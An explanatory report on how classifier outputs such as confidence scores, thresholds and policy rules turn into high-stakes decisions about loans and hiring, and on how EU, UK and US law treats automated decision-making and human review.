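# High-Stakes Classification: What Deployment Guidance Says About Confidence Scores, Decision Rules and Human Review, and How Far Practice Follows

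## How a classifier's output becomes a decision about a person

A classifier is a computer model that puts each case it receives into one of a fixed set of categories. Spam filters do this with email, and banks use the same kind of model to sort loan applicants by risk. Classification is high-stakes when the result affects rights, money, work, health or liberty. Insurers, employers, welfare agencies and courts all use classifiers this way. The provider is the organisation that builds or sells the system, and the deployer is the one that uses it to make decisions. A bank that trains and uses its own credit model is both.

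People make several choices to turn a classifier's output into a decision. When a bank uses a classifier to decide whether to refuse somebody a loan, engineers at the provider, managers at the bank and sometimes a loan officer make those choices. Much of the official advice about these systems concerns the choices rather than the model itself.

### One loan application

*De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a governance guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, describes how a bank builds a classifier for loan applicants. Developers run a learning algorithm on the records of past customers, including both those who repaid their loans and those who did not. The algorithm finds transaction patterns associated with repayment. The resulting model takes a new applicant's history and returns the probability that the applicant will repay.

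In a fictional example, a woman asks the bank for 8,000 euros. Her application passes through five steps: scoring, the service's answer, the threshold, the policy rules and human review.

The model produces one raw number per category, say 1.5 for "will default" and 1.0 for "will repay". Raw numbers are hard to interpret, so many models convert them to probabilities with a formula called the softmax, which raises the constant *e* to each number and divides each result by their total. The probability of default is then 4.48 / (4.48 + 2.72), or about 0.62, and the probability of repayment is 0.38. The two always add up to one because the model can only divide probability among the categories on its list.

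The service that runs the model then sends the bank's software at least a label, such as "refuse". Many services add a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the label is to be correct. GPTZero sells a detector of machine-written text. According to its *How do I turn the probabilities from your API into outcomes?*, the detector returns the most likely class, a probability for every class, and a grade of high, medium or low confidence.

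A confidence score need not be a probability of being right. Parikh (2026), in *To Make, or to Buy*, sent a restaurant review to Jev, a model from the startup TypeSafe AI that returns probabilities over a list of answers instead of text, and asked how enthusiastic the reviewer was. Jev gave "happy" 0.51 and "thrilled" 0.49, but reported a confidence of 0.27 in a separate field. A decision rule can therefore produce different outcomes for the same case depending on which field the developer uses. The probabilities themselves can also be poorly calibrated. In a calibrated system, stated confidence matches observed accuracy, so predictions scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time. When Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, checked Jev's answers against known labels, those scored between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time.

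The software then compares the confidence score with a threshold, the score at or above which the bank lets it decide automatically. If the threshold is 0.9, the applicant's 0.62 falls short, so the software sends her case to a person, which is known as deferral. Two measures describe a threshold's effect across many cases. Coverage is the share of cases that the software decides automatically, and selective risk is the error rate among those. In *GLiDE*, a paper from a company that makes decision models, Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026) report results for their own model on a benchmark sample. With no threshold, 81.5% of its answers were correct. With a threshold of 0.9, coverage fell to 56% and selective risk to 2.6%, leaving the other 44% of cases for somebody else to handle. Some deployers may want a stricter test. The *Decision Policies Guide* for Calibrated Explanations, a software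 package that puts a range around each probability, shows a rule that acts only when the bottom of the range clears the threshold.

The bank also has rules that no model learned. It does not lend to minors, whatever their score. It returns applications that lack a payslip, and it wants a loan officer to look at every refusal, including those scored 0.99. Explicit rules like these make up the policy layer, which sits outside the model and turns its output into an action such as approve, refuse or refer. The policy layer also has to catch contradictions. A decision model can answer many questions about one document in a single request, but Allahyar and colleagues note that their model answers each separately. It can therefore assign high probabilities to both "income is documented" and "no payslip attached", and the bank's own software must deal with the contradiction.

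Last, a loan officer opens the file, notices a new permanent contract that the transaction history does not yet reflect, and approves the loan. This is human involvement because it happens before the decision takes effect, whereas human intervention is a later review at the person's request. The distinction matters in data protection law, where automated decision-making (ADM) means a significant decision about a person without meaningful human involvement. An officer who clicks "confirm" on every file after four seconds is probably not meaningfully involved. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output when one should question it, can keep even conscientious staff from being meaningfully involved.

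### Who controls what

The score, the decision rule and the decision are distinct but easily confused. The score is an estimate, such as 0.62 for default. The decision rule sets out what to do with estimates, for instance to refer any case below 0.9, and any refusal, to a human reviewer. The decision is the act that changes the applicant's position. In principle, the provider controls the score, the deployer controls the rule, and the reviewer controls the decision, provided that the deployer has given the reviewer the power to override the software's recommendation.

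Actual products blur this distinction, and a service that returns only "refuse" blurs it most. The bank cannot tell whether the model put the risk of default at 0.51 or at 0.99. It also does not know what threshold the provider set between the two labels, or whether the provider treated borderline applicants differently. Turning the prediction "will default" into the action "refuse" requires deciding how much risk is too much for an 8,000-euro loan. That decision is the bank's to make, but here the provider has made it without the bank seeing how. If a service instead returns scores of 0.62 and 0.38, the bank has to make the decision itself.

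The way a model's probabilities are reduced to a single number can also change the decision. Allahyar and colleagues give the example of a five-level scale, from 0 to 4, on which a model assigns the probabilities 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.20. The most likely level is 3, but the probability-weighted average is 2.65. If these were risk grades and a bank refused everyone at 3 or above, the applicant would be refused a loan based on the most likely level but would get it based on the average. According to *OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026), OpenAI's Decisions API, a service that answers fixed questions about a text or image, returns the weighted average for questions of this type, so a deployer who never looks at the full set of probabilities uses the average by default.

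PromptQL, a company that builds on the Jev model, lists in *How Does Jev Handle Governance and Human Review?* what Jev's provider, TypeSafe, leaves to the customer: thresholds, review queues, logs, access control, written reasons, and approval of changes. TypeSafe suggests starting with automatic action above 0.9 and human review below 0.5. A deployer who copies those figures without testing them has in effect let TypeSafe write the decision rule. In *Measure, Don't Guess*, from the data company Snowflake, the cutoff instead depends on how many mistakes the deployer can accept and how much work its reviewers can handle, neither of which a provider knows in advance.

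Changing only the decision rule can do enormous damage, as Australia's "robodebt" affair showed. The system compared tax and welfare records and was not a learned classifier, but it too produced an output that a decision rule acted on. Caetano and colleagues recount that officials had long used such comparisons to find possible overpayments, and that a person then gathered more evidence on a subset of them. From 2015 a mismatch triggered a letter instead, and if the recipient did not reply, the government raised a debt. The comparison assumed that people earned their income evenly over the year, which was often false for those with irregular work. When a person checked the results, this flaw mostly wasted staff time, but under the new rule it produced debts that people did not owe. The government later agreed to repay over 750 million Australian dollars, pay compensation and cancel more than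 1.7 billion in outstanding debts.

### Two ways to be wrong

A false positive is a case that a classifier wrongly puts in the category it is meant to detect, and a false negative is a case in that category that it misses. Which error is which therefore depends on the category chosen. If a bank is trying to detect future defaulters, refusing someone who would have repaid is a false positive, and lending to someone who defaults is a false negative.

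A default might cost the bank most of the 8,000 euros, while a wrongful refusal costs it only the interest, perhaps several hundred euros. On those figures, the bank is better off refusing many people who would have repaid. Its accounts don't include the applicant's own loss, which may be the car she cannot buy or the more expensive loan she takes elsewhere. The bank also rarely learns of its false positives, because the people it turned away have no chance to show that they would have repaid.

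Fraud detection is difficult because fraud is rare. If 100 of 100,000 card payments are fraudulent, a classifier that catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones will flag 1,089 payments, 999 of them honest. Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens when a payment is flagged. A text message asking the customer to confirm is a small nuisance, but a suspended account can leave someone unable to pay rent. The email security company Abnormal faces a similar problem, since its software removes any message it classes as an attack from the customer's inbox. Its paper *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API* therefore measured how many attacks each of 40 models could catch if 99 in every 100 flags had to be right. Most caught only a small fraction, which shows that strictly limiting false alarms can mean missing many attacks. The emails were synthetic and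 modelled on hard cases, so the result is weak evidence about everyday mail.

The harm done by a false positive varies between medical classifiers. With a classifier that looks for tumours on scans, a false positive usually means another test and some anxious weeks, while a false negative can mean an untreated cancer. That is a reason to flag generously. With NarxCare, an American system that looks for patients who may be hiding an opioid addiction, a wrong flag can lead a doctor to withhold pain relief from someone who needs it. Caetano and colleagues cite a press account of a study in which cancer patients, whose treatment involves many specialists, made up 20% of the system's erroneous flags.

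Therefore, no threshold is neutral. Allahyar and colleagues point out that even a threshold of 0.5 is the best choice only when both kinds of error are equally serious.

### What kind of guidance, and how much it binds

Advice on all these choices comes from many bodies, and documents with similar wording can have very different force.

| Kind of guidance | Who issues it | What a deployer risks by ignoring it |
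|---|---|---|
| Law | Legislatures; courts interpret it | Fines, orders to stop, claims by the people affected |
| Regulator's final guidance | The authority that enforces the law | Usually no penalty for that alone, but the regulator will probably apply the same reading in an investigation |
| Regulator's draft guidance | The same authority, during consultation | Nothing yet, and the text may change |
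| Technical standard | Standards bodies such as ISO | Nothing, unless a law, a contract or a customer requires it |
| Voluntary framework | Public agencies, institutes, industry groups | Nothing directly |
| Vendor's documentation | The provider | Poor results, and a weaker position if something goes wrong |
| Contract terms | Provider and deployer, by agreement | Loss of the service, or a claim for damages |

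The rows overlap. Under the EU AI Act, for example, a provider that follows a standard the EU has formally recognised for this purpose is presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers. A contract can also make a voluntary framework binding, but only on the parties to the contract, so an applicant whom the bank wrongly refused can seldom rely on what the bank promised the provider.

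Documents also move from one row to another, so dates matter. When Caetano and colleagues wrote in March 2022, the AI Act was a proposal, and ISO was still drafting its standards on AI risk management and AI management systems. ISO published both standards in 2023, and the Act became law in 2024. The Act defines "high-risk AI system" as a legal category, and a use can be high-stakes in the ordinary sense without falling within it.

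### A claim about where the industry is going

Products that return probabilities have multiplied since TypeSafe launched Jev on 15 September 2026. OpenAI previewed its Decisions API two weeks later and made it generally available on 22 October, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026). Microsoft has released a model for classification, routing and verification, which Smith's *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (2026) presents as a direct rival to Jev. Google had a similar model by mid-November. According to ETV Bharat's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Launches Jev, A Chatbot That Makes Decisions Instead Of Text* (2026), the pitch is that software can act alone when the model's confidence is high and pass the case to a human when it is low.

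This might suggest a broader industry shift from interfaces that return only a label to ones that also show the model's uncertainty and let deployers set the rules for acting on it. Such a shift would involve both what providers sell and what deployers do, and evidence of one is not necessarily evidence of the other. Many of the advertised uses, such as routing support messages or choosing an AI agent's next step, are also quite different from deciding who gets a loan.

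In *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, the programmer Willison (2026) calls Jev a regression towards black-box systems because it returns a number without explaining what in the text produced it. When he asked it whether each city in the San Francisco Bay Area was a "good city", Cupertino scored highest and East Palo Alto lowest, and he could not tell why from the output. He hopes that nobody will use it to rank job applicants.

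## Finding out which rules apply

A deployer is usually subject to several laws at once, and each depends on different facts. The EU AI Act's requirements depend mainly on the system's purpose. Those of European and British data protection law depend on how each decision is made, especially whether a person had a real part in it. A bank that has a loan officer review every proposed refusal may therefore fall outside the data protection rules on automated decision-making but still be using a high-risk AI system. Which rules apply also depends on the date, because lawmakers moved several start dates in 2026, and regulators have yet to finish some of the guidance.

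The rules that apply also tend to depend on where the affected people are rather than where the company is based. An American employer that screens applicants in Paris and Leeds will probably have to deal with EU and UK law as well as US law.

### The EU AI Act and the purpose of a system

A deployer should first check whether the AI Act bans the intended use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned uses, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. An employer whose software reads applicants' emotions in video interviews is probably breaking the law already.

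Most of the Act's remaining duties on classifiers concern high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways a system can fall into that category. The first applies when the AI system is a product covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. The second applies when the system's use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* lists the annex's eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

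Annex III covers only particular uses within each of these areas. They include sorting CVs and scoring people's creditworthiness, which covers the bank's loan classifier. The entry on credit expressly excludes detecting financial fraud, so it does not cover a classifier that freezes somebody's account on suspicion of fraud, however high the stakes.

The provider's intended purpose usually determines which rules apply. Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) explains that the Commission looks for that purpose in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation, and expects them to agree. A provider that rules out recruitment in its contract while advertising to recruiters would have a weak case that its system is not high-risk. Splitting the work among several models doesn't avoid the rules either. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), if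 one model extracts applicants' skills, another scores them and a third draws up the shortlist, the Commission would treat the combination as a single system.

Article 6(3) offers a way out for an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. The provider has to show that the system meets one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
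- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in earlier human decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

The Commission reads these conditions narrowly and treats the list as complete, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026). In the Commission's examples, a tool performs a narrow procedural task if it turns a recruiter's own list of tasks and qualifications into a job description, but not if it works out the necessary qualifications itself from a general description of the job. Software that extracts information from CVs or schedules interviews can use the exemption, but a tool that ranks candidates cannot.

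An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions in Article 6(3). Profiling broadly means the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics, and a classifier that estimates whether a person will repay a loan or do well in a job almost certainly does this. The exemption will therefore rarely apply to the systems that matter most in this report. A provider that relies on it must record its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

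The Commission's draft position is that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", because it cannot change what the system is for. How people use the output may help to show that a task is preparatory, but a provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification just by requiring a person to approve the system's results. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if that oversight removed a system from the category.

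This reading is not yet settled. The European Commission missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 and published the drafts on 19 May. The general principles in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) carry a notice that the text is not final. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be binding, as the law firm Cuatrecasas (2026) points out, but a deployer that disagrees with it should have its reasons on file.

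Deployers have lighter duties than providers, such as telling people that the system is in use and assigning competent staff to oversee it. But a company can become a provider without meaning to. Data Protection Report lists several ways this can happen, including putting its own brand on another company's high-risk system and using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose. The second is a risk for anyone who builds on the new decision models. For example, an employer that sends each CV to OpenAI's Decisions API with a few questions about the applicant may have created a high-risk system and taken on a provider's duties to test, document and register it.

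The amended Article 25 requires the original supplier to help in such cases by providing documentation, disclosing known failures and giving access for testing. The supplier is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A deployer should check for such a statement before building anything.

### The postponed deadline and the missing standards

The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for products. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026.

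The high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The test applies to the type and model, so if a provider lawfully sells one copy of a CV-ranking tool in November 2027, it can go on selling identical copies for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but those for private deployers have no final deadline. The amendment does not specify how much retraining counts as a significant design change, which is a problem because many providers retrain their classifiers routinely.

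The argument for the delay is largely about technical standards. The Act's requirements are general. Article 15, for example, calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and providers need to know what that means for their products. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are meant to supply the detail. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow it are presumed to comply, which according to the European Commission means that the authorities have to prove a breach.

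The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. In October 2025 they adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures to speed up the work.

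One standard, EN 18286, has since come out. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July 2026, and the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal. It covers quality management, meaning the internal procedures a provider uses to keep its product compliant. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that providers who follow the standard are presumed to comply with Article 17 of the Act, which covers quality management. Following it does not show that a particular classifier is accurate or that anyone can oversee it.

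The rest were still in development in October. Drafts on risk management and cybersecurity had gone out for public comment by May. The standard on transparency and human oversight was much further behind. The Serbian standards institute's catalogue, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists it as a newly approved project in March 2026. Deployers will wait some time for an official technical account of how to disclose a model's accuracy or let a person overrule it.

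EU lawmakers cite delays in both the standards and the setting up of national authorities to enforce the Act, and argue that starting on time would have raised costs without justification. A provider that had guessed at the requirements in 2026 might have had to redo its testing and documentation once the standards appeared. Different countries might also have interpreted the same vague requirement differently.

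Critics can reply that providers can obey the Act without harmonised standards, which are a convenient way to show compliance but not a required one. The delay also affects people who had no part in causing it. Someone whom a hiring tool wrongly screens out in early 2027 loses protections that the original timetable would have given her, and later applicants may not get them either if the tool was released before the new deadline and never changes much. This exemption for older systems also gives providers a reason to release products before the deadline. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor voiced concern about postponing the core duties and suggested keeping the original date for some of them, such as transparency.

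The argument from standards is strongest for providers' technical duties and much weaker for deployers' duties. An employer can tell applicants that software is ranking them, and put a competent person in charge of that software, without a European standard. Lawmakers could have let those duties start in 2026, but they postponed the whole package.

The standards also may not be ready by the new dates. The Commission had proposed to link the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support. The final text sets fixed dates instead, which are easier to plan around but apply whether or not the standards are ready. How the standards bodies work is also in dispute. The European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints watchdog, called for more openness in the process in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November.

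### Article 22 of the GDPR

The postponement does not change the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Since 2018, its Article 22 has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Regulators and courts treat this as a prohibition, so the person does not have to object first. It does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

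"Similarly significant" covers decisions that don't change anyone's legal rights but still matter a great deal. The GDPR's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention, whereas a mistaken film recommendation would not qualify.

The word "solely" is harder to interpret. European data protection authorities said in their 2018 guidelines that human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the person has the authority and competence to change it. One click by an employee is therefore not enough, although it would be on a literal reading. The Court of Justice of the European Union went further on 7 December 2023 in its ruling on SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency.

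A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it her credit score. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. If that was right, SCHUFA owed her no explanation under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank, which might owe her one, did not know how the score worked.

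The Court closed this gap by reading the word "decision" broadly. It held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where the bank "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case, so SCHUFA had in effect already made the decision, even if somebody at the bank formally made it later.

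A company that produces a score rather than a verdict can therefore still fall under Article 22 if its customers follow the score nearly every time. But the ruling concerned SCHUFA, which calculated scores from its own records and for its own business. A software company that scores applicants only on an employer's instructions is usually what the GDPR calls a processor, and the employer then remains chiefly responsible. The Court also did not say how strongly a customer must rely on a score before producing it counts as a decision. It probably does if a bank refuses 95% of low scorers, but it is unclear whether it does if the bank refuses 60%.

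Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed letting companies rely on the contract exception even where a person could have taken the decision instead. EU governments agreed their position on the wider package of data protection changes in November 2026, but the package is not yet law.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles apply only to decisions made on or after 5 February 2026 (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted by the legal blog Inside Privacy, 2026).

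Under the scope test in Article 22A, a decision counts as ADM if it has "no meaningful human involvement" and has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling.

Article 22C allows a decision that meets both parts of the test if the organisation provides four safeguards. It must give people information about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. An employer in Manchester can therefore reject applicants automatically without showing that automation was necessary for a contract, whereas an employer in Munich would have to show this unless it had explicit consent or a law authorising the decision.

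Article 22B keeps a stricter rule for special category data, which includes information on health, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. A solely automated decision can use such data only if the person explicitly consents, or if the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or has legal authority. CVs often contain such information whether or not the employer wants it. For instance, an applicant may explain a gap in employment by mentioning cancer treatment, and a model that uses that information could make the employer subject to the stricter rule.

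Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement or a similarly significant effect, so a deployer needs to check for regulations as well as changes to the Act.

The ICO has not yet finalised its own guidance on how it interprets the rules. It published *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) as a draft on 31 March and closed the consultation on 29 May (ICO, 2026). According to Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026), the regulator had indicated that the final version would follow in the summer. The final version was evidently delayed, because the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on advertising dated 13 November, still lists guidance on AI and automated decision-making as forthcoming.

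A statutory code of practice on AI and ADM will follow the guidance. The ICO has had a legal duty to prepare one since 12 May 2026, and Arnold & Porter do not expect it to take effect before 2027. The code will carry more weight than the guidance because courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases. Articles 22A to 22D already apply in full, and breaches can bring fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An organisation that buys its tool from someone else is still responsible for complying.

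### The United States

The United States has no general federal law like the AI Act or Article 22. The nearest federal counterpart is memorandum M-25-21, which binds only federal agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies operate, issued it in April 2025. It replaced a Biden-era memo and merged that memo's separate categories for AI affecting rights and AI affecting safety into "high-impact AI".

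An agency's use of AI is high-impact when the output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. As under the AI Act, a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put minimum practices in place, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, trained operators and a way for people to appeal. They are supposed to stop using any system that does not comply, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver. The memo does not bind private banks or employers, but a company that sells classifiers to the government will find the memo's terms in its contracts.

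The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a broader but voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. First released in January 2023, it organises AI risk management under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST is revising it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. A deployer that cites the framework in a policy or contract should therefore say which version it means.

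Private deployers are more likely to be subject to state law. California's privacy regulator completed its regulations on automated decision-making (ADM) in September 2025. They took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using ADM for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the requirements for those decisions. The rules apply to for-profit businesses whose revenue or data use exceeds certain thresholds. Significant decisions include those about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare.

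California's scope test is more concrete than the European ones. It covers technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. When the rules apply, the business must notify people beforehand, explain the decision on request and usually let them opt out.

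Colorado's 2024 AI law, the first broad state law on high-risk AI, would have required deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to carry out impact assessments. Lawmakers first postponed its start from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which concentrates on notices, explanations of adverse decisions and human review. The new law is due to start on 1 January 2027, but given the earlier changes, a deployer would be wise to check that date again shortly before relying on it. A presidential order of December 2025 also directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order does not repeal those laws, and companies must obey them unless a court or Congress intervenes.

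### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose an employer with offices in Munich, Manchester and Los Angeles buys a tool that gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100. Each office advertises a post and receives 600 applications. A recruiter in each office opens the 30 highest-scoring files and invites ten people to interview, and the software sends everyone else a rejection.

The ranking decided the outcome for 570 of the 600 applicants, because nobody read their files. The employer might say that a person makes the hiring decision, but that is true only for the 30 applicants whose files the recruiter opened. The scope tests therefore have to be run for each applicant, not for the recruitment round as a whole. The table shows what happens if the recruiter instead reviews all 600 files properly.

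| Rules | Recruiter opens only the top 30 files | Recruiter properly reviews all 600 | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk | Still high-risk | Duties start 2 December 2027; older, unchanged systems exempt for private deployers |
| GDPR Article 22 | Prohibited for the 570 unless an exception applies | Probably outside, unless the score still drives the result | In force since 2018 |
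| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Allowed for the 570 with safeguards; stricter for special category data | Outside if the involvement is meaningful | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| California privacy regulations | Covered for the 570: notice, explanation and usually an opt-out | Outside if the reviewer meets the conditions | Compliance due by 1 January 2027 |
| California employment regulations | Covered | Still covered | In force since 1 October 2025 |

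Under the AI Act, the answer is the same in both columns. The Commission gives ranking tools as an example of high-risk systems, and this one profiles applicants, so the exemption in Article 6(3) does not apply. The Munich office's obligations depend on when the provider first sold the tool and whether its design has changed since.

Munich has a more immediate problem with Article 22. Consent is a poor basis, since applicants who want the job can hardly refuse. That leaves the argument that automation was necessary for entering into a contract. European authorities accept in their 2018 guidelines that it may be necessary for an employer with tens of thousands of applications. With 600 applications, a recruiter could read every file in a week or two, so the argument looks weak.

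The Manchester office can keep its automatic rejections if it tells the 570 what happened and gives them a working way to challenge it. Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) also notes that the UK has relaxed its rules on automated recruitment and the EU has not. This is the clearest case in which the same software, used the same way, is probably unlawful in one country and permitted in the other.

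In Los Angeles, the employer may be able to refuse opt-outs. One exception covers businesses that let people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Another, specific to hiring, requires that the employer use the tool only to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and that the tool work for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. To rely on the hiring exception, the employer would need evidence of how well the tool performs, which the provider may not be willing to supply.

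California's separate employment regulations, from its Civil Rights Council, cover tools that assist a human decision as well as those that replace it, so adding a reviewer does not remove an employer's obligations. The regulations prohibit discrimination through such tools and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years.

The second column is also less certain than it looks. Suppose the recruiter reads all 600 files but always picks the ten highest scorers. Under California's privacy test, she may still count as involved if she understood the score, analysed the files and was free to disagree. The SCHUFA ruling focuses on how heavily the outcome depended on the score. In Munich, it would be hard to argue that the score had little influence if her choices always matched the ranking. The UK test, which refers to profiling, probably falls between the two. An employer that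 wants one process for all three offices would have to design it for Munich and record how often its recruiters depart from the ranking.

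## Choosing a service: what it reveals and what its terms require

An employer or bank that buys a classifier as an online service sees only what the service returns with each answer and what the provider has published about its error rates, not the model itself. Both vary widely between products, and some of the largest vendors have recently cut back what they return.

### What to ask before signing

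Article 13 of the EU AI Act is a good source of questions to ask any vendor, although it binds only providers of high-risk AI systems and only from December 2027. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, such a system must be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". It must also come with instructions for use that cover its purpose, the circumstances that could reduce its accuracy or lead to harm, the measures for human oversight, any changes the provider has planned, and how to collect and read the logs. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in those instructions, along with the metrics it used.

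The choice of metric matters as much as the figure. A bank that knows only a classifier's overall accuracy knows almost nothing about its false positives and false negatives. In the earlier card fraud example, where 100 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate while missing every fraud.

Some of the most useful items in Article 13 are conditional. A provider has to report performance for particular groups of people only "when appropriate", and to help deployers interpret the output only "where applicable". The provider of a CV-ranking tool would struggle to justify leaving out its error rates for older applicants, but the provider is the first to judge whether reporting them is appropriate. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has a guide to these duties that covers the instructions for use part by part, which helps while the European standard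 on transparency is not yet available.

Both articles concern a system's general performance, and neither obliges a provider to return a confidence score with each result. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, does recommend such scores. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) says that systems "should provide confidence scores that help operators assess the reliability of their outputs" and should give a clear rationale for each decision. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes confidence scores alongside plain-language summaries of the system's logic. The checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, not a test of legal compliance, so a private bank can ignore it without penalty.

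The EDPS sees confidence scores partly as a defence against automation bias. It cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. The experiment is good evidence of automation bias, but it does not show that a confidence score beside each suggestion would have helped.

A deployer needs both kinds of information. Published error rates help a bank decide whether to use a classifier at all, and scores help a loan officer decide which files need a second look. Before choosing a service, a deployer should be able to answer these questions:

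- What comes back with each result: a label, a score for every label, a level, or only text?
- What does the provider claim the number means, and does the service leave out results below some cutoff?
- How often is the system wrong in each direction, on what data, and for which groups and conditions?
- Does each response identify the model version that produced it, and how will the provider announce changes?
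- Do the terms allow the intended use, and what human review or disclosure do they demand?

### Image, text and document classifiers

Conventional classifiers, which developers train for one kind of task, usually return a score with every result. For example, Amazon Rekognition, an image-analysis service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), might label a photo of a beach "water" with a score of 99 and "palm tree" with a score of 35. According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*, the score runs from 0 to 100 and indicates the probability that the prediction is correct, which amounts to a claim that the scores are calibrated. For content moderation, AWS also recommends that customers measure accuracy on their own data, which would be wise for any use.

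A picture can contain both water and palm trees, so each label has its own score and the scores need not add up to 100, unlike the softmax probabilities in the loan example. Rekognition's object detection leaves out labels that score below 50 unless the developer changes the setting, so a missing label could have scored 49 or 0.

One response can contain several scores that are easy to confuse. When Rekognition compares two faces, it returns a similarity score for the pair and a separate confidence score for each detected face. A landlord checking a tenant's identity could mistake a very high confidence that the photo shows a face for confidence that it shows the right person. Rekognition can also score whether a helmet covers someone's head, but AWS warns that this does not mean the helmet protects them adequately.

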